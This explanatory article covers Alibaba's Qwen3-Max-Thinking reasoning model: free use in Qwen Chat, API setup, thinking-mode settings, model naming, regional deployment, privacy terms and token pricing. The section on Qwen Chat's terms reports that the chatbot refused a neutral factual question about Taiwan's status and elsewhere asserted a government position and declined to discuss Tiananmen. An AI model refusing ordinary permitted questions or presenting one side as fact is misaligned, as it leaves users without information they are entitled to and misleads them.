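# Qwen3-Max-Thinking: free use in Qwen Chat, API prices and unreleased weights

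## What did Alibaba release in January 2026?

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a large language model, on 26 January 2026. The public could use it free in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot. Developers could connect their own programs to it through an API for $1.20 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, provided the input stayed within about 32,000 tokens per request. Longer inputs cost more. Alibaba did not release the model's weights, so nobody outside the company could download it. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company launched a newer flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026.

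### Tokens, chatbots and APIs

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and Alibaba charges customers by the token. A token is often shorter than a word. *Key Concepts*, a glossary from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which the software splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. The team's rule of thumb is that a token covers three to four characters of English or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese. A million tokens of English is therefore roughly 500,000 to 670,000 words, about the length of *War and Peace*. The 32,000 tokens that qualified for the lowest price are about 16,000 to 21,000 words.

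People could use the model through Qwen Chat or an API. Qwen Chat is a website, chat.qwen.ai, where a person types a question and reads the answer. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) described Qwen Chat as a trial for individual users and the API as the route for businesses.

An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send text over the internet to Alibaba's computers and get the model's reply back as data, which the program can then show to a customer, file or use in a further calculation. Alibaba sold this access through Model Studio, a service of its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud. VentureBeat, an American technology news site, reported the $1.20 and $6.00 prices at the launch, and Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* still showed them in mid-February 2026. They applied to the International service, which takes in requests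 through Singapore. Customers of the mainland China service paid less.

### What a reasoning model does

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far, including its own output. An ordinary chatbot model starts its answer straight away, but a reasoning model writes out its working first, so the answer can build on it. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, a guide for developers, recommends this approach for complex tasks such as logic and arithmetic, and warns that it makes replies slower.

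In the guide's example, someone asks a cheaper Qwen model, "Who are you". The model first writes a paragraph of notes saying it should confirm its identity, list its main functions, keep a friendly tone and avoid jargon. Then it introduces itself in a few sentences. In one logged run of the same question, ten tokens of input led to 360 tokens of output. Reasoning is wasted on a question this simple, which is a good reason to have a switch that turns it off.

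Alibaba calls the switch thinking mode. With it on, Qwen3-Max-Thinking could write up to 81,920 tokens of reasoning (the length of a short novel) before an answer of up to 32,768 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud. With it off, the model answered directly, in up to 65,536 tokens. The API returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, so a program can show one and discard the other. Developers paid the output price for both.

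### What weights are

A language model contains a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Once training ends, the numbers are the model, so anyone who has them, suitable software and enough hardware can run it without asking its maker.

*Qwen3-Max*, the Alibaba Cloud post that launched the family in September 2025, reports that the model has more than a trillion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights to process each token. Alibaba has never given a more exact size than "over 1 trillion", and it states in its model list that it does not disclose the sizes of its commercial models. Even at one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte of storage, which makes the model too large to run on a laptop.

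Alibaba gives away the weights of many other Qwen models. Qwen's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, links to two public libraries, Hugging Face and ModelScope, where people can download the files. With the weights, people can run a model on their own devices. Tongyi Lab's *The Tongyi Weekly* (2025), a newsletter from Alibaba's AI research institute, announced in its 7 November 2025 issue that people could now do this entirely on their own devices with Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, and that the lab had released weights for versions from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The same issue announced an early version of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but the only links for that model led to Qwen Chat and the API.

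Alibaba was already withholding the weights of its Max models while releasing those of most other Qwen models, as the article *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* pointed out in autumn 2025. *Qwen3-Max*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, also classes the model as closed. In its two launch posts of January 2026, Alibaba did not mention a download or explain why it wasn't offering one.

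### One model, several names

Alibaba's naming is confusing, and the confusion had practical consequences for anyone paying by the token.

"Qwen" is the whole series, and "Qwen3" is the generation that began in April 2025. Within a generation, Alibaba sells several grades through its API. Max is the most capable, Plus is the middle grade, and Flash is fast and cheap. Qwen3-Max is the top grade of the third generation and has had several versions.

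Alibaba calls each finished version a snapshot and gives it a dated name, such as qwen3-max-2026-01-23. A snapshot does not change. The undated name qwen3-max points to whichever snapshot Alibaba chooses, and Alibaba can point it to a different one later.

| Name | What it refers to | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | The family | Depends on the version |
| qwen3-max-preview | Trial version of 5 September 2025 | Available from 3 November 2025 |
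| qwen3-max-2025-09-23 | September 2025 snapshot, also Qwen3-Max-Instruct | None |
| qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | January 2026 snapshot | Available, off by default |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | The January 2026 snapshot with thinking mode on | On |
| qwen3-max | Whichever snapshot Alibaba points it to | Depends on the snapshot |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is the January snapshot run in thinking mode, not a separate model that developers can call by that name. The model list has it as "Thinking mode aka Qwen3-Max-Thinking", in small print beside the snapshot. The name could easily have misled a developer who knew Qwen's downloadable models. In that range, as the Qwen glossary explains, the ending "-Thinking" marks a separate model, and Alibaba Cloud lists those models as ones whose reasoning can't be turned off. In the January snapshot, thinking was off unless the developer's request turned it on with the enable_thinking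 setting, so a request with the right model name but without that setting did not use Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The undated name, qwen3-max, also referred to different models in different services. According to Alibaba Cloud, in mid-February 2026 it meant the January snapshot in the International and mainland China services. In the Global service, which takes in requests through Virginia, it still meant the September snapshot, which has no thinking mode.

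### From September to January

The name Qwen3-Max-Thinking was in public use for four months before there was a finished product. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates*, a dated log of API changes, lists the first Qwen3-Max preview on 5 September 2025. The official version, which answers directly, followed later that month. Its snapshot is dated 23 September, and Epoch AI dates the release to the 24th. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud described the thinking version as "still under active training" but reported perfect scores for it on AIME 25 and HMMT, two sets of competition mathematics problems. The model achieved these scores using a tool for running code and extra computation for parallel attempts.

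Customers still could not use Qwen3-Max-Thinking at the end of October. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs*, a documentation page dated 27 October, states that Qwen-Max "does not currently support deep thinking". On 3 November Alibaba added a thinking mode to the preview model, and Tongyi Lab presented the result as Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, available to anyone in Qwen Chat and to developers through the API. The lab called this an intermediate stage and again cited the perfect scores.

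Alibaba fully released the model on Monday 26 January 2026. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, reproduced the Qwen team's announcement from that day, and Song's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* placed the release late in the day. Other dates circulate because the snapshot's name contains the date 23 January and the Alibaba Cloud log lists the model under 27 January. Alibaba added thinking without raising the price per token. International customers had paid the same $1.20 and $6.00 for short inputs to the September model. However, a model that thinks writes many more tokens, and customers pay for those too.

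### What was new, and what Alibaba claimed

The January release put both modes into one finished model and changed how the model used tools. In Qwen Chat, it could search the web, draw on a memory of the user and run code, and it decided when to do so. According to Alibaba Cloud's launch post, users of earlier versions had to choose the tools by hand before each task. The team first trained the model to use the tools, then trained it further on a wide range of tasks, with feedback partly from fixed rules and partly from other models. The API version had a slightly different set of tools, which it could use while reasoning: web search, web page extraction and a code interpreter.

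The launch post also described a "heavy mode", which uses extra computation on hard questions. Models usually do this by attempting a question many times in parallel and combining the attempts. Alibaba said many of those attempts repeat one another, so its method runs fewer of them and uses the saved computation for further rounds. After each round, the model writes a short summary of its findings, and the next round starts from that summary and concentrates on whatever is still uncertain. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba reported scores of 87.4 for ordinary thinking, 90.3 for the usual parallel method and 92.8 for heavy mode. The last two used roughly the same number of tokens. The sample code in the post turns on thinking mode but has no setting for heavy mode.

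Some press reports mixed the scores for the ordinary and heavy modes. Song reported that the model scored 58.3 on a tool-use benchmark, against 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking. The 58.3 is the heavy-mode result on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, with tools allowed. Alibaba's main table lists 49.8 for the ordinary thinking mode on the same test.

Alibaba Cloud described the model's performance as comparable to that of three leading American models of the time: GPT-5.2-Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It based this claim on that main table, which covers 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, in fields including factual knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use. A shorter Alibaba Cloud news item called the performance "competitive". Both were the company's descriptions of its own model, and outside testers had their own methods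 and results.

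## How did free use in Qwen Chat work?

Anyone could use the model for free by opening chat.qwen.ai in a browser, picking Qwen3-Max from the list of models, turning on the "Thinking" switch and typing a question. The model showed its reasoning first, then its answer. *Alibaba has opened free access to the Qwen3-Max Thinking chatbot*, a report on the November 2025 preview by the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, explains how to select the model and turn on thinking. The finished model also had a thinking mode and a faster one, according to *I replaced ChatGPT with Alibaba’s new reasoning model for a day*, a Tom's Guide article whose reporter used it for a full working day.

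The reporter could watch the reasoning as the model wrote it. In the Chinese version of the service, it appeared in a sidebar. Qwen Chat may have shown less later. IntenseRP Next's *QwenLM Behavior*, the manual for an independent program that operates the Qwen Chat website for a user, describes a short summary of the thinking instead of the full text. The manual dates from after January 2026, since the program's default model is the newer Qwen3.5-Plus.

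One of the Tom's Guide test questions shows how seeing the working helped a user. Two trains leave stations 300 miles apart at the same moment and head towards each other, one at 60 miles per hour and the other at 40. They close the gap at 100 miles per hour, so they meet after three hours, 180 miles from the faster train's station. The reporter liked that the reply explained the principle and set out the calculation so that it was easy to verify. Any leading model of the time should have solved this easy problem.

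TestingCatalog reported that early testers found thinking most useful for tasks that needed tools or careful checking, and that its benefit in everyday use depended on what people asked.

### The November preview and the Chinese app

Free use began with the preview in November 2025. dev.ua reported that Alibaba had made the preview free "temporarily" on the web and in the mobile app. That report is weak evidence that Alibaba planned to end free use, because dev.ua relied on another news site, which relied on a Reddit community. The finished model was also free at its January release, and so was a later flagship, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

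People in China could also use the model through Qianwen (千问), Alibaba's Chinese-language assistant, whose name is also the Chinese name for Qwen. On 27 January 2026, *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), a hands-on report from the technology site QbitAI (量子位), said that the new model was already free to try in Qianwen's desktop and web versions. It did not mention the phone version.

### Accounts and limits

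Text chat probably did not require an account. Tom's Guide mentions a login only for making images and videos, which were also free. A developer's guide on DEV Community (2026), written in May for a later Qwen model, says people could continue as guests for a quick test, or sign in with Google, GitHub, Apple or an email address to get higher usage limits and a saved history. The two sources are consistent, though the site could have changed its rules between January and May.

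Free use therefore had limits, and signing in raised them, but it is unclear how many messages they allowed. IntenseRP Next also mentions rate limits, which cap how much a person can send in a given time, and offers a way to reuse old chats to reach them less often, but it gives no number either.

Qwen Chat's terms required users to be at least 18, or older where the local age of majority was higher.

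### Did reasoning switch on by itself?

Alibaba's two launch posts claim only that Qwen3-Max-Thinking can choose tools automatically, such as web search or running code, while working on a question. They don't claim that it can turn on thinking mode by itself when a question is hard enough to need reasoning, though some descriptions of the launch give the impression that it handled everything automatically.

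The best evidence for automatic reasoning in the chatbot is the IntenseRP Next manual, which lists three settings on the Qwen Chat website: Auto, Thinking and Fast. The name "Auto" suggests that the service picks between the other two, but the manual does not explain how Auto decides. The manual also describes the website after Qwen3.5-Plus arrived, so it does not show that the January site had the setting or that Qwen3-Max-Thinking worked with it.

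According to Qwen's documentation, a different model, Qwen3-Instruct-2507, whose weights anyone can download, may write out its reasoning automatically when a task is complex. This makes it plausible that Qwen3-Max can also reason without being told to, but doesn't show that it can.

Tom's Guide reported that the model spent more computation on tasks that were "genuinely hard". This could be true even if thinking mode never turned on automatically, since a model already in that mode can reason briefly about an easy question and at length about a difficult one. On this evidence, a free user in January 2026 who wanted reasoning was wise to turn it on by hand, as developers had to do in their API requests.

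### How the model chose its tools

The evidence for automatic tool choice is much stronger, because Alibaba Cloud explicitly said that the model chose when to use search, memory and code. A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The software around the model detects the request, runs the search or program, and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then answer, or make another request if the result is incomplete. VentureBeat noted that all the tools were available together in thinking mode, so one answer could combine a search, a calculation and the model's reasoning about both.

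Judging whether a tool is worth using is harder for the model than knowing the format of a request. Its training for this began with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower material, in this case tool use. At this stage, a model typically learns from worked examples what a valid request looks like and what to do with the result.

The feedback came in the next stage, as the model attempted varied tasks. A fixed rule can be a simple program check, such as whether the final number matches a known answer or whether code runs. Many tasks, such as writing a research summary, have no single right answer, so another model can grade the attempt. Both kinds of feedback make successful behaviour more likely next time. If the model keeps getting today's exchange rate wrong from memory and right after a search, training pushes it towards searching, without anyone having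 to write a rule that exchange rates need a search.

This is how such training usually works, but Alibaba says little about its own version. In the launch post, it does not specify the tasks, the number of examples, or whether the training penalized needless searches. It says that search and memory "effectively mitigate hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) but gives no error rates with and without them.

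Alibaba's benchmark table shows that tools helped the model on hard questions. It scored 49.8 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 30.2 without them. That difference of almost 20 points was the largest among the five models in the table; for GPT-5.2-Thinking it was 10. On BFCL-V4, which tests whether models call outside functions correctly, the model scored 67.7, compared with 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither test measures how often the model searched unnecessarily or failed to search when it should have.

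The Tom's Guide reporter most liked that the model chose its tools automatically. Other reasoning models had needed instructions about when to search, run code or double-check a result, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking moved between search, memory and code unprompted. This is one person's impression from one day, but it matches what Alibaba said it had trained the model to do.

Later versions of the site still had manual controls. According to IntenseRP Next, web search and tools had separate switches, and turning on one did not turn on the other. Users could also switch off two memory settings.

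### One question, from search to answer

量子位 tested the model on the sharp rise in memory chip prices, which was in the news at the time. It asked the model to analyse which stocks the rise had affected and to chart their prices. The request did not name any tools.

The model needed recent news and share prices, so it could not have answered the question well from its training alone. The sidebar showed it searching the web first. It then called the code interpreter to analyse the data and draw the charts. In less than a minute it produced a report on why prices had risen, which industries stood to gain or lose, and where the memory-chip business might go next.

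The request called for two tools and the model used them in a sensible order, so this is a good demonstration of tool choice. It is a poor test of accuracy, because the article does not check the charted prices against a stock exchange's records or check the explanation of the price rise. Someone thinking of buying shares would have had to do both.

In another of the site's examples, the model had to find the full text of a famous classical Chinese essay, *The Old Drunkard's Pavilion*, and replace every 也, a particle that ends many of its sentences, with 喵 ("meow"). Code suits this task because a program replaces every instance of a character, while a model rewriting a long text from memory can miss one. But as the article describes it, the task included searching for the text and calling the code interpreter, so the example shows that the model could use the tools but gives little evidence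 of whether it would have chosen them.

### What free users gave in return

Free users gave Alibaba some rights over their conversations. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Qwen Chat's terms and privacy policy at length. The quoted versions are the closest guide to the rules at the January launch, although Alibaba could have revised them before then.

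Under the privacy policy, Alibaba could use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, "including our AI models". To de-identify content, a company removes details that point to a particular person, such as a name or an account number. This is harder with conversations than with forms because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words. The policy allowed Alibaba to train on chats, but it does not prove that the company trained any particular model on them.

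Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), a comparison of 13 AI services by a company that sells data-removal services, found that Qwen users had to submit a request to keep their conversations out of training. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and six others offered a switch, though Gemini's also stopped it from saving chats to the user's history. None of the 13 would remove data from a model already trained on it. Incogni did its comparison after January, so the opt-out process may have been different at launch. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba no credit for its policy on keeping and deleting data, because the company did not disclose how a deletion request would affect data already used to build a model.

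Qwen Cloud, Alibaba's paid API service, makes a firmer promise than the free Qwen Chat. It says it never trains on customers' prompts or the model's replies.

It is unclear in which country Alibaba stored Qwen Chat conversations. Developers could choose a region for their API requests, but that does not show where Alibaba kept chatbot data. Incogni found that Qwen could share personal data with Alibaba's affiliates and with outside companies, including analytics and search providers, and that it had no separate privacy disclosures for users in the European Union. Incogni also pointed out that when the Chinese authorities ask a company for data, no independent court reviews the request and no public report records it.

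The terms also required users to agree that their prompts were not confidential or proprietary. This fits poorly with how people use chatbots at work, and with dev.ua's report, which recommended pasting in long briefs and code. An employee who uploaded an unreleased contract or a company's private source code would have broken the terms, and perhaps the employer's rules.

Alibaba also banned content for political campaigns, sexually explicit material, and tailored legal, medical or financial advice. The ban on tailored advice may have covered asking for a plan for one's own savings, but probably not asking why chip shares had moved. The company said it might use automated monitoring to catch violations.

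The terms also barred users from interacting with the service or extracting its content "in an automated manner", and from using its answers to develop competing models. On a plain reading, the ban on automation rules out using the free chatbot as an API through programs like IntenseRP Next, which operate the website automatically and pass the replies to other software.

Qwen Chat also censored political topics, even when the questions were ordinary. The Tom's Guide reporter asked for a neutral, factual explanation of Taiwan's political status, including how different governments view it, and the model refused to answer. Malik's *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* reported that in an earlier test, the Qwen chatbot instead called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China" and would not discuss the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square. Asianet Newsable's reprint,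 *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* (2025), dates the story to 18 November 2025, two months before the finished model came out. Two journalists' prompts don't show how far the restrictions reached, but they are enough to make Qwen Chat a bad choice for research on Chinese politics, where a user might get the government's position presented as fact, or no answer.

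### Why was it free?

Alibaba's launch posts do not give a business reason for making the chatbot free. One plausible motive is that a free chatbot lets people try a model before they pay for the API. Another is that the privacy policy allowed the company to learn from their conversations.

Shortly before the launch, Alibaba connected the Qianwen app in China to its shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map service Amap, according to 量子位. An assistant that helps people shop, pay and book trips can earn money for Alibaba without charging for answers.

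By August 2026 the company was preparing to charge its heaviest users. In *千问APP更新，推出五项新功能*, written for China's National Business Daily, 可杨 (2026) reported that Qianwen had added the newer Qwen3.8-Max and an upgraded thinking mode, free for everyone on phones and computers. A new office assistant, which could break a complex task into steps and carry them out, was also free, but professionals would be able to pay for a larger allowance.

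## How did developers get access through the API?

According to Alibaba Cloud's launch post, developers registered an Alibaba Cloud account, activated Model Studio, and created an API key in its console, the website where customers manage the service. They then needed a few lines of code to call the model. Activation took little more than accepting the terms of service, although some customers had to verify their identity first, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Claude Code* (2026), a guide to using Qwen models in Anthropic's programming tool.

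An API key is a string of characters that works like a password. The developer's program sends it with every request so that Alibaba can charge the right account. Anyone who copies the key can run up charges, so Alibaba's sample code reads it from a setting on the developer's machine instead of including it in the program. Customers could not deactivate Model Studio once they had activated it. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* (2025) explains that they had to delete the key to stop further calls.

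The sample code in the launch post sends the model qwen3-max-2026-01-23 a request for a short introduction to large language models, with thinking turned on, and prints the reply. People could also try models without writing code in the Playground, a test page in the console.

### The free quota

New customers who activated Model Studio in Singapore, where the International service is based, got a free allowance for each model. Alibaba Cloud's model list of 11 February 2026 gave this as "1 million tokens each", valid for 90 days after activation. That most naturally means a million input tokens and a million output tokens, since the neighbouring columns show separate prices for the two. However, an example in Alibaba Cloud's *Free quota for new users* (2026) gives one million as a model's total, so it was safer to plan on the smaller figure.

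A million output tokens covered only eight requests at the maximum length of reasoning and answer, though most requests are far shorter. All users of an account shared the quota. Each model name had its own quota, so a developer could use up the one for the January snapshot and still have the one for qwen3-max.

When the quota ran out or expired, calls continued and Alibaba began charging for them. Customers could prevent this with a switch called "Free Quota Only", which was off by default. Alibaba sent a warning when a fifth of the quota remained and another message when it was gone. The other services had no free quota.

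### Programs written for OpenAI and Anthropic

Each AI company's API expects requests in a particular format, with fixed names for the fields that hold the model name, the conversation and the settings. Many developers already had programs written for OpenAI's format. Alibaba accepted that format too, so those developers could keep their programs and OpenAI's software library, and change only the internet address, the key and the model name.

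This compatibility covered only the format. A prompt tuned for an OpenAI model could still get a worse answer from Qwen, so switching took a few minutes of editing, plus time to test the results.

Programs written for Anthropic's Claude models needed the same three changes, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Anthropic API compatibility* (2026). Text, standing instructions and developer-defined tools worked. Images, documents, citations and the fields for results from web searches and code run on the provider's servers did not. A program that sent contracts as PDF files to be summarized, for example, would have had to extract the text first.

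The most obvious use of the Anthropic format was Claude Code, a program that reads a software project's files and writes or changes code on request. It normally sends its requests to Claude, but developers could send them to Qwen3-Max instead by changing the address, key and model name. Alibaba advertised this at the launch with a short setup script.

The launch script used the address of the Beijing service, while the Python example in the same post used the Singapore one. In its February guide, Alibaba Cloud told international customers to use the Singapore address and only keys created in Singapore, so an international customer who copied the script unchanged probably got an error.

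The script also had no setting for thinking. In Anthropic's format, a program turns thinking on with a field named "thinking", which also sets a limit on the reasoning. Someone using Claude Code got Qwen3-Max-Thinking only if Claude Code sent that field, and otherwise got the same model without reasoning. Alibaba's guide does not explain how to make sure Claude Code sends it.

Claude Code uses far more tokens than ordinary chat because it scans the project folder, reads the relevant files and keeps the whole conversation history. Alibaba Cloud advised developers to start it in a folder with only the necessary files and to clear the history before a new task. It also recommended the cheaper Flash models for simple coding jobs, although the launch script had assigned Qwen3-Max to everything, including small tasks that Claude Code can give to a lighter model. Alibaba kept this route open for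 its newer models, and a later edition of the guide, Alibaba Cloud's *Claude Code*, lists Qwen4-Max as the model for the hardest tasks.

### Turning thinking on

Because thinking was off by default, developers had to set enable_thinking to true to use Qwen3-Max-Thinking. OpenAI's format has no such setting, so Python programs using OpenAI's library had to pass it through extra_body, a parameter for fields the library does not recognize. Alibaba's own format, DashScope, accepts the setting directly.

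In early February 2026, Alibaba left thinking off by default in its commercial Max, Plus and Flash models but turned it on by default in many of the Qwen models with downloadable weights, according to Alibaba Cloud. Qwen3.5-Plus, however, which Alibaba Cloud added to the model list by 16 February, had thinking on by default. Developers who had never set this option and changed the model name from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.5-Plus would have switched from direct answers to reasoning without noticing.

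Developers could turn thinking on or off for each request. A shop's customer service program, for example, could use the same model with thinking off for a question about opening hours and on for a disputed bill. The developer had to write the rule for when to turn it on.

The API returned the reasoning in a field called reasoning_content and the answer in one called content. Developers could also request a token count that listed reasoning separately, which helped them work out how much it cost. In one run of Alibaba Cloud's "Who are you" example, 172 of the 221 output tokens were reasoning.

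Most thinking models in Model Studio could only stream their output, sending it piece by piece as they wrote it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking apparently also allowed requests without streaming, since its launch example waits for the complete reply. Streaming was still better for long reasoning because the arriving text showed users that the program hadn't frozen.

### Limiting the reasoning

Developers could cap the reasoning in a request with a second setting, thinking_budget. When the model reached the cap, it stopped reasoning and began its answer. Alibaba Cloud demonstrated this by giving qwen-plus a budget of 50 tokens for the same "Who are you" question. The reasoning broke off in the middle of a sentence about the model's main functions, and the model then introduced itself normally.

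In that demonstration, the budget cut off the model's reasoning at a set length, and the model did not plan shorter reasoning to fit. That does no harm on an easy question, but on a long calculation the model might have to answer from half-finished work. A tight budget therefore saved money and waiting time but made a wrong answer more likely. A developer would have needed to try several budgets on typical questions to find one that made useful savings without causing too many wrong answers.

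### How much text, and how fast

Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, of 262,144 tokens. This normally includes the input, the reasoning and the answer. Alibaba Cloud also limited the input to 258,048 tokens, the reasoning to 81,920 and the answer to 32,768.

A single request could not reach all of these limits at once. An input of the maximum size left only 4,096 tokens of the window, very little for a model meant to reason at length. To leave room for the longest reasoning and answer, a developer had to keep the input below about 147,000 tokens, or roughly 74,000 to 99,000 English words.

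Qwen3-Max-Thinking worked only with text. Qwen3.5-Plus, available three weeks after Qwen3-Max-Thinking launched, also accepted images and video. Alibaba Cloud described it as equal to Qwen3-Max on plain text.

Alibaba Cloud's *Rate limits* (2026) allowed each account 600 requests and a million tokens a minute for the January snapshot, counting both input and output tokens. The limits were the same in the International and mainland China services. All the keys and users in an account shared these limits, so creating more keys didn't raise them.

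These limits were generous for short questions but tighter for long documents, because a fourth request of the maximum size within a minute would have exceeded the token limit. Alibaba could also enforce the limits by the second, at about ten requests a second, and so could reject a sudden burst even from a customer who was below the limit for the minute. The customer's program had to send rejected requests again, usually within a minute.

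In mainland China, the undated name qwen3-max had much higher limits of 30,000 requests and five million tokens a minute. A busy Chinese company therefore had a good reason to use that name, even though Alibaba could later point it to a different model. International customers didn't get higher limits by using the undated name, so the dated snapshot was the safer choice for them.

### What happened to customers' data

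Alibaba promised API customers more privacy than it promised users of the free chatbot, whose conversations it could use to improve its models. Alibaba Cloud said it would never train models on Model Studio customers' data. When a program called a model directly, Alibaba kept a log of the call's status with sensitive details removed, and destroyed the readable prompt and reply once the call ended.

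Other ways of using Model Studio stored more data. Alibaba's "assistant API" saved conversations with no expiry date. Applications that customers built inside Model Studio kept the conversation for 60 minutes after the last message by default. Qwen Cloud described a similar exception for its Responses API, which stores the conversation so that a program can continue it over several requests. A company with confidential material therefore had to check both which API and which model its developers were using.

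These were Alibaba's own statements about its practices, and a customer could not check from outside whether the company had deleted a prompt.

### Where the model was available

Alibaba's deployment modes determined where requests arrived, where Alibaba stored data and where the model ran. They also determined which models a customer could use. Alibaba Cloud listed the following on 11 February 2026:

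| Deployment mode | Requests arrive and data is stored in | The model runs in | Version behind qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Singapore | Any country, excluding mainland China | January 2026, with thinking |
| Mainland China | Beijing | Mainland China | January 2026, with thinking |
| Global | Virginia | Any country | September 2025, without thinking |
| US | Virginia | The United States | No Max model |

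An American firm that had to keep its data in the United States could not use Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Only US mode guaranteed that both storage and computation stayed in the country, and its only general-purpose commercial models were Plus and Flash.

Global mode did not solve this problem, even though it stored data in Virginia, because Alibaba could run the model anywhere in the world. The description of International mode rules out mainland China, but the description of Global mode does not. Alibaba says it deletes prompts after a direct API call. If so, there is little left to store in Virginia, and where the prompt is processed matters more than where data is stored. Global mode would not have met the requirements of a firm whose contract or regulator required processing in the United States.

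Global mode offered qwen3-max-preview, the trial version with a thinking mode, but not the finished Max reasoning model.

The American firm's best option was probably qwen-plus-us, the middle-grade model in US mode. Its thinking mode had the same 81,920-token reasoning limit as Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and its million-token context window was almost four times as large. The firm would have had to use a weaker model to keep its data in the United States.

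By April 2026, Alibaba had added modes for the European Union and Hong Kong, each of which kept storage and computation within its own region. Alibaba Cloud listed the January snapshot in both, so a European company with a similar rule about data could now use Qwen3-Max-Thinking through Frankfurt. US mode still had no Max model, and Global mode still had the September version.

### Resellers and a university

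Developers could also buy access from companies that offer many firms' models through one account. OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 300 models, added Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 9 February 2026, two weeks after the launch. No provider has served the model there since 8 November, according to OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026).

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and web applications, sold access to the model through a similar service, AI Gateway. Vercel's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking now available on AI Gateway* noted that developers didn't need an Alibaba account. Vercel also gave $5 of credit every 30 days to users who had never made a payment, and they could spend it on the model.

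Both companies listed the model under a name ending in "qwen3-max-thinking", although Alibaba's own API had no model with that name. Vercel's sample code contains only this name and a question, with no separate setting for thinking. The resellers' naming was easier to understand and probably kept some developers from mistakenly calling the January snapshot with thinking off.

Vercel's announcement was less clear about tools. It listed Qwen Chat's tools, including memory, but Vercel's page for trying the model listed the API's tools, which do not include memory. A developer who wanted a program to remember a user's preferences would have been wise to build that feature separately.

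A reseller could simplify sign-up and billing, but without the weights it could not run the model on its own machines. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also resold Qwen3-Max, passed requests to Alibaba Cloud's endpoint. Using an American reseller therefore did not help a firm that had to keep its data in the United States.

OpenRouter's customers did not use the model much. In April 2026, OpenRouter showed a daily total of 13.7 million input tokens, 692,000 reasoning tokens and 646,000 completion tokens. One Alibaba account could have used that many tokens in about 15 minutes without exceeding its rate limit. The figures exclude customers who bought directly from Alibaba, so they are a poor guide to the model's total use.

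Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) offered the January snapshot to its staff and students from 1 March 2026 through Bailian, the Chinese name for Model Studio. PolyU's *Qwen3-Max (2026-01-23)* (2026) presents the snapshot as two models, one for reasoning and one for chat, so users could choose between them without knowing about `enable_thinking`.

The university charged credits for use and gave staff and students an allowance each month. In its example, a person's allowance is 1,850 credits, enough for about 1.3 million output tokens if the inputs are short. The credit rates have the same digits as Alibaba's dollar prices for mainland China, which suggests that the university bought access there rather than through Singapore.

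## What did one API request cost?

A request to Qwen3-Max-Thinking cost about six cents for a medium-length document and could cost more than two dollars at the model's limits. Alibaba had one price for input (the text the developer sent) and a higher one for output (the text the model wrote). Both prices depended on the length of the input. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed three price tiers for its International service:

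| Input tokens in the request | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| 32K to 128K | $2.40 | $12.00 |
| 128K to 252K | $3.00 | $15.00 |

The reasoning and the answer both counted as output, so the cost of a request was:

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price + tool fees

### A worked example

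Suppose a developer sent a 20,000-token report, or roughly 10,000 to 13,000 English words, with a question about it. The model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, and used no tools.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20,000 | $1.20 | $0.024 |
| Reasoning | 5,000 | $6.00 | $0.030 |
| Answer | 1,000 | $6.00 | $0.006 |
| Total | 26,000 | | $0.060 |

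Reasoning accounted for half the cost of the request, and the answer accounted for a tenth. A company that sent a thousand such requests a day would have paid about $1,800 a month.

A request with a report twice as long cost $0.168, or 2.8 times as much. Its 40,000 input tokens put it in the second pricing tier, where the input and output prices were twice as high. At first-tier prices, it would have cost $0.084.

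### The jump at 32,000 tokens

Alibaba priced all the tokens in a request at the rate for the tier its input fell into, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, a price list from September 2026 or later. If the input was slightly over a threshold, the higher rate applied to every token, not only to the excess as it usually does with income tax.

One extra input token could therefore double the cost of a request. With the same reasoning and answer as before, an input of 32,000 tokens cost $0.074 and one of 32,001 cost $0.149. At 128K, both prices rose by only a quarter.

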